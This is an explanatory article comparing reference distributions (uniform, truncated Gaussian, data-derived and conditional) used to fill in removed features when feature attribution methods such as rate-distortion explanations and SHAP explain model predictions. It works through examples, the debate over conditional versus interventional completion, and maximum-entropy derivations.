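# Uniform and truncated Gaussian reference distributions for explaining model predictions, compared with data-adapted ones

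## What a reference distribution is and why explanations need one

A feature attribution method identifies which parts of an input a trained machine-learning model's output depended on. These parts, called features, are usually pixels in a photograph, or entries such as income and loan duration in a credit application. Many attribution methods remove some features, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such methods, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. Most of these methods remove a feature by replacing its value with another. When the replacement value is random, the probability distribution it is drawn from is called the reference distribution.

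The substitution is necessary because most models cannot run on part of an input. A classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels needs all 784 numbers to compute its score, so any missing pixel value must be replaced with another number. No number is inherently neutral. In a greyscale image, for example, zero is a black pixel. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a medical classifier whose prediction shifts towards "healthy" when unimportant regions of an image are masked, even though the tumour is still visible.

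People who control the training can avoid the problem in two ways. They can train a separate model for every subset of features, as the first version of an attribution method called IME required, but this takes 2^d models for d features. Or they can hide features at random during training, so that the network learns to handle missing features. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) did this in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* with networks that play Connect Four, hiding the colour of some of the pieces. This made the networks play somewhat worse. Against a search program limited to 1,000 simulated games, a network trained with up to half of the colours hidden won 66% of its games, while one trained on full information won about 94%. Anyone who has to explain a finished model can't use either method and must choose replacement values.

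### Kept sets and expected distortion

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, defined relevance using random replacement. Their classifier f takes an input x with d features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely x is to belong to a certain class. (For a model with many classes, f is usually the score of the predicted class.) The analyst picks a kept set S of features that stay at their original values. The analyst then draws a random vector n from the reference distribution V and forms a completion y, a full input that takes its values from x on S and from n everywhere else. The classifier can process y like any other input.

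A single draw shows little, so the definition averages over all of them. The expected distortion of S is

D(S) = E[ ½ (f(x) − f(y))² ],

where E stands for the mean over random completions y. When D(S) is close to zero, the features in S hold the score in place for nearly all the values that V supplies for the rest. Keeping every feature gives zero distortion trivially, so the useful question is how few features are enough. The rate-distortion function answers it for each tolerance ε:

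R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }.

This is the size of the smallest kept set whose expected distortion stays within ε. The rate-distortion explanation (RDE) method searches for such a set. Some later papers drop the factor ½ or measure the change in the score differently, so distortion values from different papers may not be comparable.

The name comes from information theory, where rate and distortion describe lossy compression. The kept set corresponds to the compressed file, its size is the rate, and the error in the score is the distortion. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) illustrates this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have the same classifier. Alice has an image that the classifier labels "monkey", and she wants to convey this to Bob, who cannot see the image. She may send him only a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the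 rest with random values and runs the classifier. Alice does best to send the pixels that mattered most for the label.

Bob draws his random values from V, so Alice's best choice depends on V. Suppose the classifier relies partly on a dark background. Alice doesn't need to use any of her allowance on the background if Bob tends to fill gaps with dark pixels, but she may have to if he fills them with bright noise.

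For classifiers that answer only yes or no (1 or 0), a more direct definition is available. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, call S a δ-relevant set for f and x if a random completion preserves the answer with probability at least δ:

P( f(y) = f(x) ) ≥ δ.

This is the same requirement as a limit on the expected distortion. With outputs of 0 and 1, the squared difference (f(x) − f(y))² equals 1 when the completion changes the answer and 0 when it does not. Its mean is therefore the probability of a change, and

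D(S) = ½ (1 − P( f(y) = f(x) )).

The probability on the right is at least δ exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. For instance, a kept set that preserves the answer in 95% of completions has a distortion of 0.025.

An earlier, stricter notion from logic is the prime implicant explanation, a kept set that guarantees the answer for every possible completion and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. It corresponds to δ = 1 and needs no reference distribution because it doesn't involve probabilities. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that it is too strict for images. Changing a small region is often enough to flip an image classifier's answer, so the kept set would have to cover much of the image to guarantee the answer for every completion, even when the object is small. Requiring the same answer for only most completions gives smaller sets, but "most" is defined only relative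 to a distribution.

Their toy example makes the dependence easy to compute. The input is a string of eight bits, 01000010, and the classifier answers yes if a string contains three zeros in a row. Keeping bits 3, 4 and 5, all zeros, guarantees a yes. If only bits 3 and 4 are kept and fair coin flips set the other six (the uniform distribution), the answer stays yes in 25 of 32 cases. This pair is therefore 0.78-relevant and has a distortion of about 0.11. No single bit has a relevance above 0.59. At a tolerance of ε = 1/8, which means preserving the answer at least 75% of the time, the smallest set that qualifies has two bits.

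The number of relevant features depends on the reference distribution, even when the classifier, input and tolerance stay the same. If each replacement bit is 1 nine times out of ten, the same pair preserves the answer in only 19% of completions, and the smallest kept set grows from two bits to three. If each replacement bit is instead 0 nine times out of ten, about 98% of strings with every bit replaced contain three zeros in a row, so the smallest kept set is empty.

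### The Shapley value needs the same choice

SHAP and related methods do not look for a kept set. They give each feature a number, its Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the payoff of a joint venture among the players. In an explanation the features are the players. Start with no features, add them one at a time in random order, and note how much each arrival changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders:

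φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The remaining ingredient, v(S), is the score when only the features in S are present, and a finished model does not provide it. The usual remedy is again to fill the gaps at random and average, v(S) = E[f(y)], which takes a reference distribution.

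RDE and the Shapley value use the completions differently. The expected distortion splits into two parts:

D(S) = ½ (f(x) − v(S))² + ½ Var[f(y)].

The Shapley value depends only on the mean score v(S), whereas the distortion also depends on the spread of scores around it. For example, if an input scores 0.5 and the completions of a kept set score 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the mean equals the input's score, but the distortion is 1/8.

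The choice of V also determines the total credit divided among the features. The Shapley values of all features add up to f(x) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the mean score when V supplies every feature. In the bit-string example, this total for the eight features is 0.58 when the replacement bits are fair coin flips, 0.99 when they are mostly ones, and 0.02 when they are mostly zeros.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, a result its defenders often cite. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this result applies only once someone has chosen v, and that the versions of v in use give very different attributions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the reference distribution as part of what SHAP estimates. On that view, two analysts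 with different reference distributions are estimating different quantities, and drawing more samples will not make their results agree. Sampling error adds further disagreement. In a lending example from the same paper, two runs of one SHAP procedure on the same model and applicant gave lists of the top three features with none in common.

### The options, from uniform noise to inpainting

The table arranges the common choices roughly by how much they take from data, starting with the least.

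| Reference distribution | Source of a replacement value | What it takes from data | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any value in the allowed range, all equally likely, separately for each feature | At most the range | Unconditional |
| Truncated Gaussian | A normal distribution restricted to the allowed range and rescaled to total probability one | At most the range, if the analyst sets centre and spread by hand | Unconditional |
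| Gaussian fitted to training data | A normal distribution with the mean and variance, or covariance, of the training data | Averages, spreads and sometimes correlations | Unconditional |
| Values from other data points | The same feature in a randomly chosen example from the dataset | The values that really occur, with their frequencies | Unconditional |
| Conditional model | An estimated distribution of the removed features given the kept ones | How removed features depend on kept ones | Conditional |
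| Inpainting model | A generative model that fills removed image regions plausibly from what is visible | The structure of whole images | Conditional |

The last column records whether the kept features influence the draw. In an unconditional completion, Bob fills in the image without looking at the pixels that Alice sent. In a conditional completion, he looks at them first and draws values that fit them. The first four options need only one distribution V for all kept sets, while a conditional option needs a different distribution for each kept set and each input.

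A distribution can be closely fitted to data and still be unconditional. In their 2019 experiments, Macdonald and colleagues used a Gaussian whose mean and variance or covariance they estimated from the training images. With the covariance included, the removed pixels vary together as they do in real images, but they don't depend on the kept pixels. Copying values from other data points is also unconditional. KernelSHAP, the standard practical version of SHAP, takes all the missing values from one randomly chosen example, so they fit each other but may not fit the kept values. If the left half of a photograph were kept, the right half would come from a different photograph. Quantitative Input Influence, an older method, draws each feature separately, so it also loses the fit among the removed features.

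At the uninformative end, the 2010 version of IME replaces features with uniform draws between their lowest and highest values. For tabular data, LIME by default divides each numerical feature into bins based on the data, picks a bin other than the one that holds the original value, and draws from a truncated normal distribution inside it. The replacement thus depends on the original value, and Covert and colleagues argue that such a feature is not fully removed. They raise the same objection to blurring, a common choice for images, because a large object such as a mountain is still visible after blurring. A truncated Gaussian over the whole allowed range avoids this problem if its centre and spread do not depend on the original value. Replacement by a constant, such as zero or mid-grey, is the limiting case, with all the probability on one value.

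Nobody knows the true conditional distribution of real data, so each conditional method approximates it. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pre-trained models for tables. For images, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) propose an inpainting network in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*. The network receives the visible part of the image and random numbers, so repeated runs give different fillings. Prediction Difference Analysis, another image method, conditions only partially, drawing removed pixels given only the pixels that border them.

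Unconditional and conditional sampling from the data give the same distribution if the features are statistically independent, because the kept features then carry no information about the removed ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions of v agree only under this condition. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, nor are income and loan size in a typical credit file.

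## Deciding whether the explanation is about the model or about the data

When features depend on one another, conditional and unconditional completions can give very different explanations of the same prediction. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about which to use. Most write about Shapley values, but the dispute also applies to expected distortion. These researchers usually call unconditional completion "marginal" or "interventional" and conditional completion "observational".

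### A classifier that ignores ships

For example, a classifier might have two yes-or-no features, ship and water, which record whether a photograph shows each. It outputs 1 if there is water and 0 otherwise, and it ignores the ship feature. Half the photographs in the dataset show a ship. Water appears in 98% of the photographs with a ship and in 2% of those without one, so half of all photographs show water. The photograph to explain shows both, so its score is 1.

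Suppose the analyst keeps only the ship. Under uniform completion, the replacement value for water is 1 half the time and 0 half the time. The score therefore changes in half of the completions, and the distortion is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. Keeping nothing at all also gives 0.25, so keeping the ship achieves nothing. Under conditional completion, the draw for water takes the ship into account and comes out as 1 in 98% of cases. The distortion is then only ½ × 0.02 = 0.01. A search for the smallest kept set at a tolerance of 0.01 could return the ship alone, although the classifier never uses it. (Keeping only the water gives zero distortion under both kinds of completion, but that set is no smaller.)

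The Shapley values need the mean score v(S) for each kept set:

| Kept features | Mean score, uniform completion | Mean score, conditional completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ship | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Water | 1 | 1 |
| Ship and water | 1 | 1 |

With two orders to average over, uniform completion gives

φ(ship) = ½ [ (0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1) ] = 0,

φ(water) = ½ [ (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5) ] = 0.5,

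and conditional completion gives

φ(ship) = ½ [ (0.98 − 0.5) + (1 − 1) ] = 0.24,

φ(water) = ½ [ (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.98) ] = 0.26.

The total is 0.5 either way, but conditional completion gives almost half of it to a feature that the classifier ignores.

A second classifier bases its score only on the ship. On the same photograph, uniform completion gives the ship 0.5 and the water 0. Conditional completion gives the ship 0.26 and the water 0.24, nearly the same as for the first classifier. Yet the first classifier scores a ship in a dry dock 0, and the second scores it 1. An analyst learns very little from the conditional values about which classifier is in use.

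### The causal argument for unconditional completion

When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined v(S) with conditional completion. Because the conditional distribution is hard to compute, their software approximated it by unconditional sampling, assuming that the features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that this approximation is itself the right quantity, and that trying to improve it by conditioning is a mistake.

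They first distinguish the real feature, such as whether the photograph shows water, from the input, which is the number the program receives. In ordinary use, the program copies the input from the real feature, so the two have the same value. But an analyst can enter any number, whatever the photograph shows.

A model's inputs cause its output because the program computes the output from them. Janzing and colleagues need no other causal knowledge, so they can leave open whether one real feature causes another, or even whether the real outcome causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms.

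Computing v(S) means fixing the inputs in S at chosen values and looking at what comes out. In the causal theory of Judea Pearl, this is an intervention, written do(X_S = x_S), and it differs from an observation. Someone who observes a ship in a photograph has evidence that there is also water. Someone who types a 1 into the ship input has no such evidence, because typing it does nothing to the water input. The other inputs therefore keep the distribution they had before the intervention:

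E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ],

where Y is the model's output and X_R stands for the removed inputs, drawn without regard to x_S. The right-hand side is unconditional completion.

If the model ignores a feature, that feature's Shapley value is zero under any unconditional distribution, because the score of each completion is the same whether the feature has its original value or a random one. For the same reason, adding an unused feature to a kept set in RDE leaves the distortion unchanged, so a smallest kept set never contains one.

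Conditional values lack this property, as Sundararajan and Najmi showed on real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients, using Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The final model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but conditional Shapley values still assigned credit to the other seven features. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who relied on conditional values in a fairness audit might conclude that a model uses a protected characteristic even though the developer kept it out.

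This does not contradict Shapley's theorem. His rule that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing applies to the function v. Under conditional completion, v can change when the ship joins the kept set, even though f does not depend on the ship. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker rule, under which a feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data depends on it. The ship could then receive credit without breaking the rule, since photographs with and without ships differ in how likely they are to show water.

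The experiments by Janzing and colleagues add little to the argument. They used linear models and took the true contribution of a feature to be its coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Over 1,000 runs, on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data, unconditional values came closer to this target than conditional ones. But for a linear model, the unconditional Shapley value equals the target by definition, apart from sampling error. The experiments therefore show how far conditional values can depart from the target, but they don't show that it is the right target.

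### What conditional values assume about causes

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, extends the argument by asking what causal picture would make conditional values correct. For a linear model f = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂, with both features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and with correlation ρ, the conditional Shapley value of the first feature is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

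If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is zero, but φ₁ = ρβ₂x₁/2 is generally nonzero. For the ship-and-water classifier, after rescaling, ρ is 0.96, β₂ is 0.5 and x₁ is 1, so φ₁, the ship's value, is 0.24, as before.

Rozenfeld then shows that, with two features, the conditional value is the average of two causal explanations. In one, the first feature causes the second and is credited with everything it implies about the second. In the other, the roles are reversed. If ships caused water, the ship would get 0.48 and the water 0.02. If water caused ships, the ship would get 0 and the water 0.5. The conditional values are the averages, 0.24 for the ship and 0.26 for the water. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional completion turns correlation into causation in both directions at once, so analysts should avoid it when features are correlated.

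The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on how someone reads the numbers. Conditional values do credit causes that do not exist if the reader takes them to describe what produced the output. The reader can instead take them to describe how much a feature reveals about the output, which requires no causal assumption. For example, knowing that a photograph shows a ship makes a high score more likely, whatever the reason.

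Rozenfeld also concedes that unconditional draws can combine values that never occur together, such as an age below 16 and a driving licence, so the model has to extrapolate to score them. He regards this as a practical problem that analysts can at least partly fix, but sees the problem with conditional draws as one of principle.

### The case for conditional completion

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, instead want v(S) to be as close as possible to the prediction f(x) when only the features in S are known. The conditional mean is the best choice because it has the smallest expected squared error. Someone told only that a photograph shows a ship should guess 0.98 for the first classifier's score. The unconditional answer, 0.5, ignores the information that the ship's presence gives about the score.

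They tested several ways of estimating the conditional distribution against the original KernelSHAP, which samples unconditionally. In a simulation with three equally correlated features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every conditional method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a harder simulation with ten features and skewed distributions, KernelSHAP's mean error was 1.182, against 0.199 for the best conditional method. These tests treated the conditional Shapley values as the true ones, so they show that unconditional sampling estimates those values poorly, but not whether an analyst should want them. Janzing and colleagues' experiments treat the unconditional values as true, so they can't settle the dispute either.

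Aas and colleagues used both the conditional method and KernelSHAP to explain a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, such as the average balance and its variation. The methods largely agreed on features that were almost independent of the rest, but gave very different values for strongly dependent ones. Aas and colleagues also sorted the features into twelve groups of related ones and added up the values within each group. For one customer, the methods still disagreed: the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the conditional method lowered it most according to KernelSHAP. A bank explaining its decision to this customer could therefore give opposite accounts of the same model, depending on which method it used.

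### Two purposes, two answers

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither unconditional nor conditional values are right in general. Unconditional values are "true to the model" because they describe how a particular model responds to its inputs, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they also reflect how the features are related in the world. They illustrate each with a case.

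In the first case, a bank has refused a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by unconditional and by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking, they set up to ten features to their average, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the unconditional ranking, because the conditional ranking had spread credit to features with little or no effect on the model.

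This result was inevitable. The model is linear in the log odds, so a feature's unconditional value is exactly how much the log odds fall when that feature moves to its average. The experiment is better read as a demonstration that unconditional values directly show what would change this model's output.

They do not tell the applicant what would make default less likely in reality. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the familiar example of ice cream and drowning. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more of them if the sales figure goes up, but ice cream sales do not cause drownings. They prove that, under strict conditions, the features whose change alters the prediction on average are exactly the direct causes of the real outcome. The data must contain all the relevant variables,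 their statistical dependences must match the causal structure, no feature may be a consequence of the outcome, and the model must reproduce the conditional probabilities exactly. An explanation that is true to the model therefore describes real causes only in special cases.

Chen and colleagues' second case comes from biology, where the model is only a means of finding which genes matter. They took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as the causes of a simulated drug response. They trained a Lasso model on the data and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The ranking from conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 true genes at every position in the list. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include the true cause,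 but conditional values still give the dropped genes some credit.

Unlike the loan experiment, this one measured both methods against an answer that neither of them defined. Chen and colleagues also trained an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Unconditional values for that model found true genes about as well as conditional values for the Lasso, so the experiment does not show that finding them requires conditional values. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the computation for the conditional values took six hours. An analyst who is free to choose the model can therefore pick one that spreads credit over correlated features and explain it with unconditional values.

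Conditional completion can give credit to a feature the model does not use, which may be a fault or a benefit depending on the purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional completion because it correlates with the inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi consider such credit a false alarm, but Chen and colleagues suggest it could help detect when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out. They add that simpler checks, such as measuring the correlations directly, can do this too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and concludes that both choices have serious drawbacks, because conditional methods need an additional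 model of how the features relate and unconditional ones evaluate the model on off-data inputs.

### Bringing in real-world causes

Janzing and colleagues' argument depends on treating inputs as separate from real features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, decline to make that separation, because people who ask for an explanation usually want to know about causes in the world. In their example, season affects temperature, temperature affects bicycle rentals, and a model predicts rentals from temperature alone. Unconditional values give the same explanation for the predictions on two days at 13 degrees Celsius, one in autumn and one in winter. But 13 degrees is warm for a winter's day, and Heskes and colleagues argue that a good explanation should reflect this. They also object that unconditional values ignore root causes, such as genetic markers, that act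 through other features.

This answers the causal argument, but it does not defend conditional values. Heskes and colleagues also describe a model that predicts hotel occupancy from season and ignores temperature. Conditional values still credit temperature, although making a day warmer would not change the season. Their own method draws the removed features from the distribution that would result from setting the kept features in the real world, which requires at least partial knowledge of what causes what.

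In the ship example, their method would probably give the same result as that of Janzing and colleagues. Ships and water appear together in photographs because they share a common cause, the location, which is usually the sea or a harbour. Intervening on the ship, for example by adding one to a photograph of a desert, does not change the distribution of water, so the ship's value is again zero.

Heskes and colleagues also split each value into a direct part, which comes from the model's use of the feature, and an indirect part, which comes from what the feature implies about other features. Conditional values can be split in the same way. The ship's 0.24 is then entirely indirect and the water's 0.26 entirely direct, which shows that the classifier does not use the ship. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also aims to explain both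 the model and the dependences among its features. Reporting the parts separately removes much of the risk of confusion, but still requires estimating the conditional distribution.

### Practice in 2026

Common software has moved towards unconditional values. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SHAP package had already changed its explainer for tree-based models in line with their argument. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of software of this kind use unconditional values by default. Many users therefore get an explanation of the model, rather than of the data, without having chosen it.

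Researchers have not converged in the same way. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) adopts the unconditional definition, citing its interpretation as an intervention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from the same month, calls the conditional definition standard and does not pursue the unconditional one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial and computes both versions for prediction tasks on US census data.

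Some recent work on conditional values concerns the data more than any model, as Chen and colleagues' distinction would suggest. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) measures the importance of genes with conditional values and requires features to enter in an order that fits the causal structure. *cc-Shapley* (2026) questions conditioning even for this purpose, because two unrelated variables can become correlated once an analyst conditions on a third that depends on both. A feature may then appear important for an outcome with which it has no real connection, so the method intervenes on the other features instead of conditioning on them. Being "true to the data" can mean either describing associations in a dataset or finding causes in the world, and conditional values are suited only to the former.

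### From unconditional to uninformative

The causal argument supports only the requirement that the replacement values not depend on the kept ones. It does not justify using uniform noise. Janzing and colleagues' own formula draws the removed inputs from their joint distribution in the data.

They made that choice because they ask why a prediction differs from the model's average prediction on real data. If V is uniform, the Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction on noise, which is of little use to an applicant who wants to know why their score is worse than a typical applicant's. But separating inputs from real features does not require asking this question. An analyst who can enter any number can also pick the numbers uniformly, and doing so is still an intervention on the model, so the causal argument permits uniform noise but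 does not favour it.

The rule about unused features does not favour it either, since the ship gets zero under every unconditional distribution. In the original example, uniform draws and draws from the data also give identical results for water, because exactly half of the photographs show water. Suppose instead that the photographs come from a harbour camera and 98% of them show water, whether or not a ship is present. Conditional and unconditional sampling from the data then both give water a Shapley value of only 0.02, and keeping nothing gives a distortion of 0.01. With uniform draws, these figures are still 0.5 and 0.25.

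Both results correctly describe the same classifier. Draws from the data show that water does little to set this photograph apart from other harbour photographs. Uniform draws show that the score depends heavily on the water input, which is hard to see in the harbour data because that input hardly ever varies.

Changing the reference can also change which feature ranks first. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the input. If both features are always replaced with 0, each gets a Shapley value of ½. If the first is always replaced with 1 and the second with 0, the second gets all the credit. Neither choice of replacement values depends on the kept features, so both are acceptable under the causal argument.

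Attributions also depend on whether unconditional draws keep the correlations among the removed features. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the same product of two features, in a dataset where both are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. If both replacement values come from one data point, as in KernelSHAP, the average output is 0.5, and each feature of the input (1, 1) gets 0.25. If each feature is drawn separately, which in this dataset is the same as drawing uniformly, the average output falls to 0.25, and each feature gets 0.375. Janzing and colleagues choose to keep the correlations because intervening on the kept inputs gives no reason to disturb the others, so an analyst who wants to remove the correlations needs some other reason.

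Independent uniform noise removes the need to choose between conditional and unconditional completion, since the two coincide for independent features. This formal convenience would not satisfy Aas and colleagues, whose definition refers to the distribution of real data.

The differences among unconditional distributions are large enough for users to notice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value on credit, health, income and fraud data. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, judged whether a case was risky and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Relative to the average explanation, the odds of a "clear" rating were about 21% lower when features were drawn uniformly and 52% higher when each feature was drawn separately from the data. Both versions are unconditional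 and treat the features as independent, so they differ only in how closely each feature's values follow the data. However, clarity is a poor guide to correctness. None of the eight versions reliably made participants' decisions more accurate, though conditional explanations made participants more confident.

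## Setting up a uniform or truncated Gaussian reference distribution

The causal argument does not determine where unconditional replacement values should come from. One option is to draw them from a distribution that reflects no dataset, or as little of one as possible. Analysts usually make "as little as possible" precise by maximizing entropy.

### Maximum entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 that someone who knows only a few facts about a quantity should choose, among all distributions that fit those facts, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. For a feature with C possible values it is

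H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

in units called nats. A feature that always takes the same value has an entropy of zero.

If the analyst knows nothing beyond the list of possible values, the answer is the uniform distribution. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is never negative. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026), a paper on making trained models forget some of their training examples, gives the divergence of p from the uniform distribution U:

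KL(p, U) = ln C − H(p).

No distribution can therefore have an entropy above ln C, and only the uniform one reaches it. For a continuous feature between l and u, an integral replaces the sum and ln(u − l) replaces ln C, but the argument is the same. On the range from 0 to 1, the uniform distribution has an entropy of ln 1 = 0 and every other distribution has a negative one. (Continuous entropy can be negative, so only differences between values matter.)

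Fixing the mean and variance as well changes the answer. The analyst then maximises the entropy with one Lagrange multiplier per constraint: λ for the total probability, a for the mean and b for the mean square. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

−ln p(x) − 1 + λ + ax + bx² = 0,

so p(x) is proportional to exp(ax + bx²) on the allowed range. If b is negative, this is a truncated Gaussian, cut from a normal distribution with centre μ = −a/(2b) and variance σ² = −1/(2b). If a and b are both zero, it is uniform. If b is positive, the curve bends the other way and can peak at both ends of the range.

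On the range from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5, b is negative exactly when the required variance is below 1/12, the variance of the uniform distribution. Real data can require a positive b. MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, has a mean brightness of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31 over all pixels. No truncated Gaussian on this range has that mean and standard deviation. The maximum-entropy distribution with these values has peaks at black and at white, which suits images made up mostly of black background and white strokes.

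### The truncated Gaussian in numbers

Let g be the density of the standard normal distribution and G its cumulative distribution function. For a normal distribution with centre μ and spread σ, cut to the range from l to u, define

α = (l − μ)/σ, β = (u − μ)/σ, Z = G(β) − G(α).

Z is the share of the original distribution that lies inside the range. Then

density: p(x) = g((x − μ)/σ) / (σZ) for l ≤ x ≤ u, and zero elsewhere,

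mean: μ + σ (g(α) − g(β))/Z,

variance: σ² [ 1 + (α g(α) − β g(β))/Z − ((g(α) − g(β))/Z)² ],

entropy: ln( σZ√(2πe) ) + (α g(α) − β g(β))/(2Z).

For example, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 on the range from 0 to 1, the cut-offs are α = −2 and β = 2, so Z is 0.954. By symmetry the mean stays at 0.5. The variance is 0.0625 × (1 − 0.226) = 0.048, which gives a standard deviation of 0.22. The entropy is −0.014 − 0.113 = −0.13 nats. A uniform distribution with the same entropy would cover an interval of length 0.88, about an eighth shorter than the full range.

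With the centre still at 0.5, σ determines where the distribution lies between a constant and uniform noise:

| σ before truncation | Standard deviation after truncation | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | −0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.220 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.270 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.284 | −0.001 |
| Uniform | 0.289 | 0 |

Beyond σ = 0.5, choosing a truncated Gaussian instead of uniform noise makes almost no difference.

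Truncation makes the standard deviation of the replacement values smaller than σ. To get a standard deviation of 0.25 around a mean of 0.5, the analyst has to set σ to about 0.34. If μ is off-centre, truncation also shifts the mean away from μ. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, the replacement values have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.17.

To draw a value, the analyst can take a uniform random number w between 0 and 1 and compute

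x = μ + σ G⁻¹( G(α) + wZ ).

The analyst can instead draw from the ordinary normal distribution and discard values outside the range, which rejects under 5% of the draws in the first example. Clipping, which moves each outside value to the nearest limit, gives a different distribution. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, it would turn 34% of the replaced pixels exactly black.

By the maximum-entropy rule, a truncated Gaussian is the right choice only when there is a reason to fix the mean and variance, such as keeping replacement values near the input. *SMACE* (2021), which presents a method for explaining systems that combine several models with decision rules, tests its explanations by drawing 1,000 truncated Gaussian values for each removed feature. It does not use uniform draws because they would distort explanations meant to be local, and it truncates the Gaussian because some features have a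 limited range. The spread of this Gaussian comes from data, so a distribution's shape alone does not make it uninformative.

### Reasons to use uninformative noise

The first reason is transparency, since "independent uniform draws between 0 and 1" completely describes a reference distribution. Anyone who has the model can reproduce it, including an outside auditor without access to the training data, and it stays the same when a dataset's owner adds or removes records. With yes-or-no features, the relevance of a kept set can also be found by counting, as the share of all possible completions that preserve the answer, so it depends only on the classifier and the input.

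Uniform noise also makes the size of a kept set easier to interpret. Wäldchen and colleagues compare their δ-relevant sets with anchors, a 2018 explanation method that looks for a rule, usually a set of fixed features, under which the answer stays the same with high probability. Among such rules, the method selects the one with the largest coverage, the probability that a random input satisfies the rule. When all features are fair coin flips, a rule that fixes k of them has a coverage of 2^−k, so the smallest kept set also has the largest coverage. When some values are more common than others, a rule that fixes two common values can cover more inputs than a rule that fixes one rare value, so the smallest set may not have the largest coverage.

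Another reason is that uniform noise does not shrink a feature's relevance when its value is common, as draws from the data did for water in the harbour photographs. If a share q of the photographs contains water, draws from the data give water a Shapley value of 1 − q in a photograph that shows it. When q is 90%, this value is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for uniform draws. In a photograph without water, the value is −0.9 with draws from the data and −0.5 with uniform draws. In RDE, keeping nothing in a photograph with water has an expected distortion of only 0.05 with draws from the data. At a tolerance of 0.05, the smallest kept set is empty, although the classifier depends entirely on one feature.

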